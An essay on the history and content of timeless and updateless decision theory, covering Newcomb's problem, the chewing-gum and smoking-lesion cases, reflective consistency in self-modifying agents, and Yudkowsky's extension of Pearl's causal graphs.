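# Timeless and Updateless Decision Theory: The Singularity Institute's Work of 2009 to 2012 and What AI Safety Research Made of It

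## The problems, the rival theories and the people involved

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are theories of rational choice for agents whose decisions other parties can predict, copy or read from source code. Eliezer Yudkowsky devised TDT at the Singularity Institute, a small American charity concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who was not on the Institute's staff, presented UDT on an internet forum in August 2009. Between then and 2012, they and a few others, including Vladimir Nesov, Vladimir Slepnev and Gary Drescher, found defects in both theories, fixed some of them and rebuilt parts of the work as proofs about computer programs. They wanted a decision rule that a machine able to rewrite itself would have no reason to discard. They started from an older philosophical dispute between causal decision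 theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), each of which does badly in a well-known problem that the other handles well.

### Expected utility, computed in two ways

CDT and EDT both hold that the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility. Each act open to an agent may lead to various outcomes, and the agent gives every outcome o a utility u(o), a number that measures how much it wants that outcome. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. For someone who values only money, a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50.

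The probabilities in the sum depend on the act, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the two camps differ over what kind of dependence should count. EDT uses ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σₒ u(o) · p(o | a)

Here p(o | a) is the probability of o given the news that one performs a. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a later paper from the same institute, describe the EDT agent as asking which act would be the best news to hear about. CDT puts a different probability in the same place:

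EU(a) = Σₒ u(o) · p(o | do(a))

The operator "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He represents a system as a graph in which each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and a mechanism at each node sets the variable's value from its direct causes and independent noise. To find p(o | do(a)), one removes every arrow into the node for the act, sets that node to a, leaves the other mechanisms unchanged and calculates the probability of o in the altered graph. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, because low pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not change the chance of rain. A CDT agent treats its own act like the push of the finger, so anything the act does not cause keeps the probability it had before.

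Philosophers formulated CDT in other ways before Pearl, and still do, but his notation is useful here because TDT modifies his graphs. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) wrote that a reader would have to study two things to reconstruct his theory, Pearl's work and the debates over Newcomb's problem.

The two formulas give the same result when an act correlates only with its effects, as in most everyday decisions.

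### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced philosophers to the best-known case in which the rival theories diverge. Nozick credited the puzzle to the physicist William Newcomb. He imagined a being with a long record of correctly predicting people's choices and no known errors about the reader's own. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. The predictor put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has since left, and the agent cannot change what is in the boxes.

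| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility equal dollars. For an EDT agent the sums are:

- one box: p × 1,000,000
- both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

The first is larger when p exceeds 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, which is 0.5005. At the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000. Because the prize in box B is a thousand times the prize in box A, the threshold is low and the problem does not require a supernatural predictor. An acquaintance who guessed right 51 times in 100 would be enough, since one box would be worth $510,000 and both would be worth $491,000. Yudkowsky and Soares add the technical exception that EDT does not recommend one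 box to an agent that is already certain it will take both.

A CDT agent treats the prediction as unaffected by its choice, so it uses the same probability, q, that box B is full whether it takes one box or both. Taking only box B is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

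People who take one box therefore leave much richer on average. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational person who finds box B empty could not have filled it by choosing differently. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this reply to the philosopher James Joyce. Gibbard and Harper, whose 1978 paper did much to establish CDT, also favored two-boxing.

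A Newcomblike problem, named after Newcomb's problem, is a decision problem in which something in the world depends on a prediction, copy or correlate of the agent's decision.

### The chewing-gum case

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, EDT would look like the better theory for anyone who wants the money. The usual counterexample is a medical one. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, his paper of 2010, tells it about chewing gum. A study finds that about 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, against about 10% of those who do not. Then a second study turns up a gene that most gum-chewers carry, and the researchers break down the death rates accordingly:

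| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

(The 90% and 10% must be approximate, because no mixture of these groups gives more than 89% for chewers or less than 11% for abstainers.) In both rows, chewers are less likely to die. Gum protects the throat, and it looks deadly in the first study only because the gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum.

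When an agent does not know whether it has the gene, what it should do depends on which formula it uses. EDT weights the rows by the probability of the gene given the act. Suppose 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers carry the gene. The chance of death given chewing is then 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 85%, and given abstaining it is 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11%, or about 15%. The EDT agent therefore abstains, because abstaining is evidence that it lacks the gene, even though abstaining does not affect the gene and makes death somewhat more likely whether or not the agent has it.

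CDT uses the same probability of having the gene whether the agent chews or abstains, because chewing does not cause the gene. If half the population carries it, chewing gives a 48.5% chance of death and abstaining gives 55%. Chewing lowers the risk whatever the proportion, by 3 percentage points if nobody has the gene and up to 10 if everybody has it, so the CDT agent chews.

Ellery Eells defended EDT on this problem by arguing that the gene must work through something the agent can notice, such as a craving for gum. Once the agent has noticed its craving, chewing gives it no further evidence that it has the gene, so an EDT agent may chew after all. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the resulting version of EDT also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

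Philosophers more often tell the story about smoking. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms's work of 1980, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. They value the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000, which shows how closely the case resembles Newcomb's. In both, a process that the agent's act cannot affect settles whether it gets the million, and the agent then decides whether to take a sure thousand. Gibbard and Harper concluded from the resemblance that a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke or take one box and refrain. But the agent that wins the most takes one box and smokes. Yudkowsky wanted a single rule that gave both of those answers, so he had to find how a predictor differs from a gene in a way that matters to the choice.

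### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example in game theory of how two people can both do worse by each pursuing their own advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version in which an agent plays against her perfect psychological twin, and both know that they reason in the same way. They sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

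A CDT agent defects because her choice has no effect on the twin's, and defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too.

David Lewis showed in 1979 that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The table of boxes above describes this case too if "take only box B" is replaced with "cooperate" and "box B is full" with "the twin cooperates". The arithmetic is also the same, so an EDT agent cooperates with an imperfect twin as long as the chance that their choices match is above 0.5005. She defects against a stranger whose choice is uncorrelated with hers, as the CDT agent does. The case is more realistic for computer programs than for people, because anyone can run the same code twice.

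### Earlier attempts

In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation based on what he called superrationality. He reasoned that if a problem has a right answer, two fully rational players will both find it. They can therefore ignore the cases in which they choose differently and compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and mutual cooperation has the higher payoff. The argument applies to symmetric games between players who recognise each other as equally rational. It gives no direct guidance when the players' payoffs differ or when the players are only partly similar.

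Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) came closer to what followed. The book tries to reconcile a mechanical, even deterministic, universe with ordinary ideas about consciousness, choice and ethics. Drescher argued that a machine can make real choices in such a universe, because choosing means working out what would happen under each possible action and then acting on the result. He applied this idea to Newcomb's problem and to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he thought was arguably reducible to Newcomb's problem. He argued that if defecting is the right choice for me, it is also the right choice for another player in the same position, and that my cooperation may entail the other player's even though it cannot cause it. Drescher presented these ideas at the Institute's 2009 Singularity Summit in a talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, and joined the discussions that led to UDT's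 later versions.

Yudkowsky and Soares name the philosophers David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn among others who had similar ideas. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists a more obscure case, a May 2007 blog post by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about his conversations with Joshua Von Korff. Von Korff had apparently found a procedure that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but still smoking in the smoking lesion problem. It is unclear whether he ever wrote it up.

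### Who did the work, and where

The Singularity Institute was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In its *December 2012 Newsletter*, its director told supporters that it had spent twelve years largely on building a movement and would now change both its direction and its name. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and now distributes the papers of this period under that name.

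Most of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in February 2009 and seeded with his earlier blog posts. People there had discussed TDT for some time before they could read it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) explained that he was writing because he saw little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon, and had decided to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own. One commenter on the post complained that people kept using the name TDT for unpublished material and asked what they thought they were talking about. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients* post, which summarized material he said really needed "a mini-book", followed six days after Dai's.

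Dai had been thinking about such questions for years before 2009. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists the encryption library Crypto++, a proposal for digital cash called b-money that the Bitcoin white paper later cited, and the everything-list, a mailing list he founded in 1998 on the hypothesis that all possible universes exist. In March 2006 he sent that list a message he later called a "proto-UDT".

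Much of the technical work took place on a private mailing list, decision-theory-workshop, whose contributors included Drescher, Dai, Nesov and Slepnev. Forum posts were sometimes tidied versions of emails, and some ideas became public only later. Drescher sent the list a problem in April 2010 in which an agent can simulate its own predictor, and Slepnev published it in May 2011. Dai proposed a further version of his theory to the list in 2011, and public descriptions of it date from 2013 and 2014.

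Some of this work came from people outside the Institute's staff. Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, was a programmer at Google. He became a research associate of the Institute on 1 December 2011, as he mentioned that month in a postscript to Slepnev (2011), *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. He had then been publishing on the subject for more than a year. The position was unpaid, and he told readers that he did not want to be a paid researcher while he could support himself by programming. Google allowed him to do the work, he said, though not on company time. A reader's congratulations under the same post suggest that Nesov had a similar position by then. In its 2011 strategic plan, the Institute proposed to recruit more associates and have them work, along with its own researchers, on open problems in "Friendly AI" theory, its term for the design of advanced AI with goals that are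 safe for people.

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Slepnev claimed priority only for his particular formalization. It built on Nesov's idea of "ambient control", which built on Dai's UDT, which built on Yudkowsky's TDT. Ambient control is the idea that an agent can influence a fixed program or theory in which its decision plays a part, even if nothing there refers explicitly to the agent. This chain is a fair guide to who took up whose ideas, though Dai's 2006 message shows that UDT also had a separate origin. Nesov also posed the problem of counterfactual mugging, which became a standard argument for UDT, five months before Dai's post, and Slepnev shared credit with him for the basic idea of the halting-oracle model.

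The main steps came in this order:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | Nesov poses counterfactual mugging |
| 13 August 2009 | Dai describes UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* |
| 19 August 2009 | Yudkowsky summarises TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* |
| February 2010 | Dai corrects UDT so that the agent chooses a whole policy, a plan covering every possible observation |
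| 2010 | Yudkowsky's long paper on TDT appears |
| August 2010 | Slepnev publishes an agent that decides by searching for proofs |
| May 2011 | Slepnev makes Drescher's problem of the simulated predictor public |
| December 2011 | Slepnev publishes the halting-oracle model |
| March 2012 | Slepnev gives an example of a proof that misleads such an agent and makes itself true |

Almost none of this work appeared in academic journals. The Institute published Yudkowsky's paper itself, and most of the rest consisted of forum posts, with objections in the comments. According to *Fun fact of the day*, a 2012 LessWrong post, the Institute's research fellows and associates had five peer-reviewed publications on all subjects between 2000 and 2011. When a reader urged Slepnev to polish the halting-oracle result for a mainstream journal, Slepnev replied that Dai and Drescher ought to be co-authors and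 that games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma needed to be worked out first.

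## Why a self-modifying machine needs a stable decision rule

The Singularity Institute judged a decision theory by whether a machine that could edit its own program would keep following it. If such a machine worked out that another rule would serve its goals better, it could switch to that rule, and its designers would have checked a rule it no longer used. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes the aim as a theory of agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their own source code. The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* calls such rewriting inherently risky, which is another reason to want a decision rule that gives the machine no reason to do it.

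In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky builds this criterion out of an older and narrower one, dynamic consistency.

### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if it would never want to commit in advance to a different choice from the one it would make when the time came. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz formulates this requirement as the principle that an agent can rationally choose a plan if and only if it can rationally carry it out. He writes that one might expect this of an agent that keeps the same basic desires, updates its beliefs by conditional probability and knows that it will choose rationally at every step.

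Many people choose inconsistently between gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised. They prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the player has only a 34% chance of getting to play. Yudkowsky shows how to take money from someone with both preferences. In his example, a switch determines the prize, which is $2,400 on setting Y or the 33-in-34 chance of $2,500 on setting X. The switch starts at Y, and before noon the player pays a penny to move it to X. At noon Yudkowsky rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. If the game continues, the player pays another penny to move the switch back to Y before it determines the prize at 12:05.

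A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem seems to have the same fault. Before the predictor fills the boxes, the agent would pay money to bind itself to taking one box, but once they are filled, it takes both. A CDT defender can answer that the agent's preferences never change, because it always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and pays for the commitment only to influence the predictor.

Yudkowsky argues that the time of a decision matters only if it changes what the agent receives. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that decided last week to take one box and an agent that decides at the last second both get the million. He calls a problem time-invariant when the timing of the decision doesn't affect the outcome, and he considers an agent dynamically inconsistent if it wants to pay to commit early in such a problem.

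He invented a problem called Newcomb's Soda to show that EDT does no better. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. The chocolate soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda does the same for vanilla. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate either flavor had drunk the matching soda. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla receives $1,000. An EDT agent's expected payoffs depend on when it decides:

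| | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Committing before the soda | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Choosing after the soda | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The agent would pay to commit itself to eating vanilla ice cream, because a commitment made before it gets the soda is not evidence about which soda it will get. Without the commitment, it eats chocolate. Yet the ice cream has no influence on which soda it gets, and an agent that eats vanilla gets the same reward no matter when it decided to.

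Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, though one said chocolate first. He conceded that the sample was small, but the three had given the answers they would have committed to in advance, and neither CDT nor EDT gives both of those answers.

### Reflective consistency

Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes to have a different one. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wants its future self to use an algorithm that chooses differently. He uses a problem called the Alphabetical Box to show that an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent.

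In one thought experiment, a superintelligence offers an agent box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent picks a box by the rule "take whichever comes first in the alphabet". Taking box A to save her does not work, because the superintelligence monitors the agent's reasoning and can tell that it weighed the consequences. An AI with access to its own code could add an exception for this case and save her. It would have changed its algorithm without changing its preferences about outcomes, and nobody would conclude that weighing consequences is irrational.

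A bad decision rule can also be reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky notes that an agent that always takes the alphabetically first option will never switch rules, because no rival theory's name comes before "alphabetical".

### The argument against CDT

The case that CDT cannot last in a self-modifying machine has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine that can rewrite itself will replace its decision rule if it expects another rule to serve its goals better.
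2. A machine that follows CDT, and expects to face certain Newcomblike problems, expects another rule to serve its goals better.
3. Such a machine will therefore stop following CDT.

The claim about replacement applies to a machine that cares only about outcomes. Yudkowsky recalls Isaac Asimov's remark that he would take only box A, which holds the thousand dollars. An agent that valued its way of thinking above any sum of money would refuse to change, and Yudkowsky calls it consistent "only trivially so". The machine must also be able to compare rules, but Yudkowsky knew of no formal method for calculating the expected utility of whole algorithms and could compare them only on particular problems. A real machine would also have to consider the risk of a botched rewrite, and might prefer an easier commitment, such as handing one decision to a simple program.

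A self-modifying machine might patch its decision rule rather than replace it entirely. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent keeps causal decision theory but adds an instruction to take only box B in Newcomb's problem.

One objection to the claim about expectations is that nobody meets superhuman predictors. Yudkowsky answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man stranded in a desert promises a passing driver $100 for a lift to town. The trip would cost the driver $20 in food and gas. She is entirely selfish and can read faces. Once in town, the man will have no selfish reason to pay, and if the driver sees this in his face, she will leave him in the desert. She cares whether he will pay, not how he reasons about it. If he values his life at $1,000,000, the figure in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, being someone who pays is worth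 the $100 even if it raises his chance of rescue by only one in ten thousand.

A CDT agent could pay to protect its reputation. That is enough if drivers judge people only by their past acts, but not if they also read faces. Reputation also fails when the agent knows which problem in a series is the last. In the last of five Newcomb problems, a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so the agent has no reason to take one box in the fourth problem, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier problem.

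Yudkowsky argues that CDT is the wrong way to calculate even if other people's treatment of us depends on our dispositions only to a degree of 0.0001. He is right about the calculation, but it may still lead to the right choice. With the standard payoffs in Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If the predictor is right 50.01% of the time, an agent that takes full account of the correlation takes both boxes, as CDT recommends. How often CDT's error would lead a machine to a worse choice depends on how well others can predict the machine and how much is at stake.

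### A rewrite at 7:00

What the machine turns into depends on when the predictors scan it. Suppose a CDT agent will play Newcomb's problem this afternoon, once against each of two predictors who are right 99% of the time. The early predictor scanned the agent's program at 6:00 and has already filled her box B or left it empty. The late predictor will scan whatever program is running at 8:00 and will fill her box B or leave it empty then. At 7:00 the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself.

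Let q be the probability it assigns at 7:00 to the early predictor's box being full. It then compares the instructions it could give its successor:

| Successor's instruction | Against the early predictor | Against the late predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | q × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |

The agent tells its successor to take one box from the late predictor, because the rewrite will cause her prediction. It tells its successor to take both boxes from the early predictor, because the rewrite cannot cause anything that happened at 6:00, so q is the same in both rows. Under CDT, this policy is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one box from each predictor.

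But the early predictor read the program before it made this calculation. She could work out that the agent would rewrite itself and how its successor would choose, so she has almost certainly left her box empty. On average, the successor gets $11,000 from her and $990,000 from the late predictor, for a total of $1,001,000. A machine that took only one box from each predictor would average $1,980,000.

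Arbital's *Son of CDT* takes its title from the usual name for this successor. The cut-off depends on causal order, not clock time, so the successor treats a prediction made at 8:00 from a copy of the 6:00 program like one made before the rewrite. Any further programs the successor writes inherit this cut-off. Each treats a prediction as depending on its decision only if the predictor's information came from something causally downstream of the original rewrite.

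In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky described the decision theory that a self-modifying CDT agent would adopt as "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT". Its cut-off is only the moment when the agent was first able to edit its code, yet the successor loses most of a million dollars whenever someone predicted its choice from information older than that. Cooperation also fails. If two copies of a CDT agent rewrite themselves on separate computers, their identical successors still defect against each other, because their resemblance comes from the program they shared before 7:00. Yudkowsky wanted an agent that would choose well without advance warning or a change to its code.

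Yet Son of CDT is stable, because it calculates that it would gain nothing from another rewrite. A builder who wanted only a machine that kept its decision rule could settle for it. To prefer TDT on these grounds, the builder has to count the money lost to early predictors as a real loss, which a CDT agent at 7:00 does not do.

### Decision-determined problems

For any decision rule, one can imagine a being that fines people for using it. Every rule would fail a test that counted such cases, so Yudkowsky had to say which problems are fair. Doing worse than other agents does not by itself show that an agent has a worse decision rule. In the chewing-gum case, people with the gene die more often than people without it, whatever either group decides, so their deaths are not evidence that they reasoned badly.

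He starts from a problem's mechanism, the procedure that computes what each agent receives. A problem is decision-determined if its mechanism uses no property of the agent except what the agent chooses in past or future decisions. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism uses the agent's choice twice, once when the predictor decides whether to fill box B and once when the agent takes its boxes. It never uses the agent's algorithm. The mechanism can also involve chance, so the problem still qualifies if the predictor is right only 90% of the time. Nozick's original version does not qualify, because the predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin.

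The definition concerns the mechanism because past results can mislead. Suppose that everyone who chose vaccine A was sick for a week, and everyone who chose vaccine B was sick for a month, but only people with one genotype have tried B. B would make people with the other genotype sick for only a day. The payoffs depend on genotype as well as choice, though the past results make them seem to depend on choice alone. Someone who knows all this and has the second genotype would be foolish to choose A.

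CDT fits a narrower class, which Yudkowsky calls action-determined problems, where the mechanism refers only to acts the agent has already performed. No agent does systematically better than a CDT agent on problems of this kind. For the wider class of decision-determined problems, he constructs an agent named Gloria, who knows the mechanism, lists what each choice yields for the sort of agent that makes it, and picks the one with the best result. No other agent can systematically outperform her on this wider class, so she never wishes for a different algorithm.

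He also argues that a CDT agent who can make binding resolutions, and who expects problems of this kind, will resolve to do whatever Gloria would do and so become exactly like her. This holds only if the agent makes the resolution before any predictor has gathered information about it. The agent that rewrote itself at 7:00 would act as Gloria does with the late predictor, but not with the early one.

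Parfit's hitchhiker shows that the definition is slightly too strict. A man whom the driver leaves in the desert never decides whether to pay, so the mechanism has to refer to what he would decide. Yudkowsky treats the case as suitable for Gloria if the driver is an ideal predictor. This requires reading "decides" as "decides or would decide". With an ordinary driver, he calls the case only "decision-contaminated", because some people blush more readily than others for reasons unrelated to what they will do.

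Dai posted a harder case in a comment on *Ingredients*. A person must submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against programs that run TDT. Mutual cooperation scores 5 each, mutual defection scores 1 each, and a lone defector scores 6 and the other player 0. The TDT programs can read the submitted code, but each has an even chance of facing it or another TDT program. If the submission runs CDT, a TDT program expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The CDT program defects and scores 6, whereas a submitted TDT program would score 5. Even a person who follows TDT should therefore submit a CDT program.

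Yudkowsky answered that the case lies outside the problem class. The TDT programs respond to how the submitted program's choice depends on theirs, so the same act earns different payoffs for different algorithms. This is a fair reading of his definition, but it means TDT's guarantee doesn't cover programs that inspect each other's reasoning, which is one of the situations he and Dai wanted a new theory to handle.

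### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they are not rich. Gibbard and Harper replied for the two-boxers that the predictor rewards irrationality. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis writes that one-boxers see a choice between a million and a thousand, but that nobody can choose between taking the million and leaving it, whether or not it is already there. Joyce has a two-boxer called Rachel make his defence. She admits that she wishes she were more like Irene, a one-boxer. Joyce explains that Rachel is wishing for Irene's options, not approving of her choice.

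Yudkowsky replies that the predictor rewards a decision regardless of the method used to reach it. The predictor fills box B for anyone who will take only that box, including someone who picked it alphabetically, and leaves it empty for anyone who will take both, however good their reasons. Rachel is only wishing to be a person who takes one box.

This answers the charge that the predictor is prejudiced against CDT, but it does not settle whether taking one box is rational. Both sides can accept his account of the mechanism and still disagree about what a fair comparison holds fixed. A two-boxer compares people who face the same box contents, and those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. A one-boxer objects that this comparison is unfair because what is in the opaque box depends on the decision. Calling decision-determined problems fair therefore assumes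 the one-boxer's side of this disagreement.

Yudkowsky's answer therefore begs the question as a proof that CDT is irrational, but he does not claim to have given such a proof. He says he has shown that CDT is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes real ones. A CDT agent can check this narrower claim with its own formula, so the claim does not beg the question against CDT. But the agent's formula supports the rewrite at 7:00, including the exception for early predictors.

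Philosophers have mostly argued over how to compare one-boxers' results with two-boxers'. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue in which the one-boxer counts long-run riches as evidence of rationality if everyone faces the same choice repeatedly. The two-boxer objects that this compares people who had different opportunities, and must then say which comparison would be fair. In *Newcomb University*, another dialogue, a footnote suggests a reply for defenders of CDT, that an agent need not be embarrassed by a bad result if all its available outcomes were bad. It adds that opponents may define "available" differently, which leaves the dispute unresolved.

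Others have asked whether the appeal to riches favors EDT. Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which he claimed EDT agents foreseeably do worse than CDT agents. *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), by Ahmed and Price, argues, among other things, that his example is subtly incoherent. A more recent draft, *EDT and the Ostrich*, offers a new case against EDT and argues that this case also reveals a flaw in the appeal to riches.

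Gibbard and Harper had tried to refute that appeal with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the subject learns what is in box B before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Of a million subjects, 10,000 found $1 million in box B, and only 100 of those also took the $1,000. EDT and CDT both advise taking it, since the subject already knows that the $1 million is there. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave the $1,000 and concluded that something must be wrong with an argument that recommends leaving it. Schwarz also considers taking both boxes the rational choice in this version.

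Yudkowsky accepted the conclusion they found absurd. He argued that an agent choosing its algorithm beforehand would choose one that leaves the thousand dollars behind, and that a person who rejects every rule whose advice looks absurd by their current rule can never change rules. EDT also fails his test here, so replacing CDT with its established rival would not have given him the agent he wanted.

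## Timeless decision theory: choosing the output of a computation

Timeless decision theory (TDT) keeps the causal graphs of CDT. A CDT agent imagines setting its own physical act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, while a TDT agent imagines setting the output of the computation it is running. Anything else that runs the same computation, such as a copy or a predictor's simulation, then gives the same output in the imagined case. Yudkowsky reaches this theory by adding nodes to Pearl's graphs for the results of calculations that nobody has yet carried out, then treating the agent's own decision as one of those results.

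### Two calculators

Pearl's graphs rely on a rule called the Markov condition. Roughly, if neither of two events affects the other, someone who knows all their common causes learns nothing about one event from seeing the other. Suppose someone rolls a die on Earth and sends the number in sealed envelopes to Mongolia and Neptune. At each place, another person rolls a second die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. The two sums correlate only because they share the first number, so anyone who already knows it learns nothing about the sum in Mongolia from hearing the sum on Neptune.

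Yudkowsky shows that calculators do not fit this pattern. In his example, one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune will each multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer at the same moment, too far apart for any signal to pass between them. An inspector has examined both and knows their complete physical state. She has not done the multiplication, but a trustworthy source tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she gives each a probability of 50%.

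By the Markov condition, the two screens should now be independent, since the inspector knows everything about their physical causes. She would then have to give a 25% chance to Mongolia showing 669186 while Neptune shows 669168. The bets she would accept show that she believes no such thing:

| Bet | Price | Expected payout if the screens were independent | Expected payout if they must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
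| $10 if Mongolia shows 669186 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $10 if Neptune shows 669168 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 | $0.10 | $25 | $0 |
| $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168 | $2 | about $1.58 | $2.10 |

A sensible person refuses the $100 bet even at ten cents and pays $2 for the last bet, which is certain to win. Adding the factory that made both calculators to the graph does not help, because the inspector has already learned from her examination everything she could learn from the factory.

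Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the abstract result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. Each screen then depends on its calculator's physical state and on this result. Nobody can observe the node directly, so people learn its value only through a physical process they trust to track it, such as a pocket calculator or a calculation on paper. Once they know it, the only uncertainty left about the screens is local, such as the chance that stray radiation hits a transistor. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* adds a case in which two calculators show 56,088 for another product and a third shows 56,086. People treat the three readings as evidence about one correct answer, as they would treat three symptoms of one disease.

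Yudkowsky uses the arrows to claim only that uncertainty about a calculation combines with other evidence in the same way as uncertainty about a hidden cause. He does not claim that a number physically affects the electrons in a calculator. Uncertainty about a calculation is logical uncertainty, which means uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows.

Some statisticians would object that a product is fixed and so can't meaningfully be given a probability. Yudkowsky answers by imagining a forced choice between two gambles. In one, the chooser is shot if the product is 669186. In the other, the chooser is shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, which gives a 15/16 chance of death. Anyone who prefers the gamble on the product is assigning 669186 a probability below 15/16, and enough choices of this kind would narrow that probability to about 50%.

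He also distinguishes computations from algorithms. "Multiply" is an algorithm whose output depends on its inputs, while 678 × 987 is a computation, fully specified and with only one possible output. Two agents that run the same algorithm on different inputs may therefore choose differently, and TDT does not treat their choices as a single decision.

### The agent's own decision

Pearl's surgery removes every arrow into the act, as if nothing had caused it. This works for an experimenter who flips a coin to decide what to do, because the coin is unconnected to anything else in the experiment. It can fail when people decide for themselves. For example, a researcher testing whether wet pavements cause rain might wait for the rain to stop before pouring the water, and her decisions would then correlate with the weather. Yudkowsky concludes that an accurate graph must include the causes of decisions,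 including one's own decisions. When the computation behind a decision runs in more than one place, the graph also needs a node for the computation's output, as it did for the calculators.

Yudkowsky applies this to Newcomb's problem through a character called Andy, whose mind runs on a computer that others can copy exactly. The experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings at 7:00 and run the copy through the problem. They put the million in box B if the copy takes only that box, and leave the box empty if the copy takes both. Andy chooses at 8:00. An observer who has inspected Andy's complete state at 7:00, but cannot work out what he will do, still expects Andy and the copy to choose alike. The graph therefore has a node for the output of Andy's decision process, with arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's. Another arrow runs from the copy's choice to box B. Yudkowsky calls this kind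 of graph a timeless decision diagram.

The diagram only describes what depends on what, and someone could use it to make predictions without following TDT. An observer who thinks there is a 60% chance that Andy will take one box should also think there is a 60% chance that box B is full. The same is true of Andy if he guesses his own choice in advance.

To turn the diagram into a decision rule, the agent performs surgery on the new node. In the short version that *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives, the agent does three things:

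1. It draws a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations.
2. It takes into account what it knows about the starting state of its own decision computation.
3. For each possible output of that computation, it sets the output node to that value and calculates the expected utility.

It then returns the output with the highest total. In the notation used earlier for CDT, the quantity it calculates is

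EU(a) = Σₒ u(o) · p(o | do(C = a))

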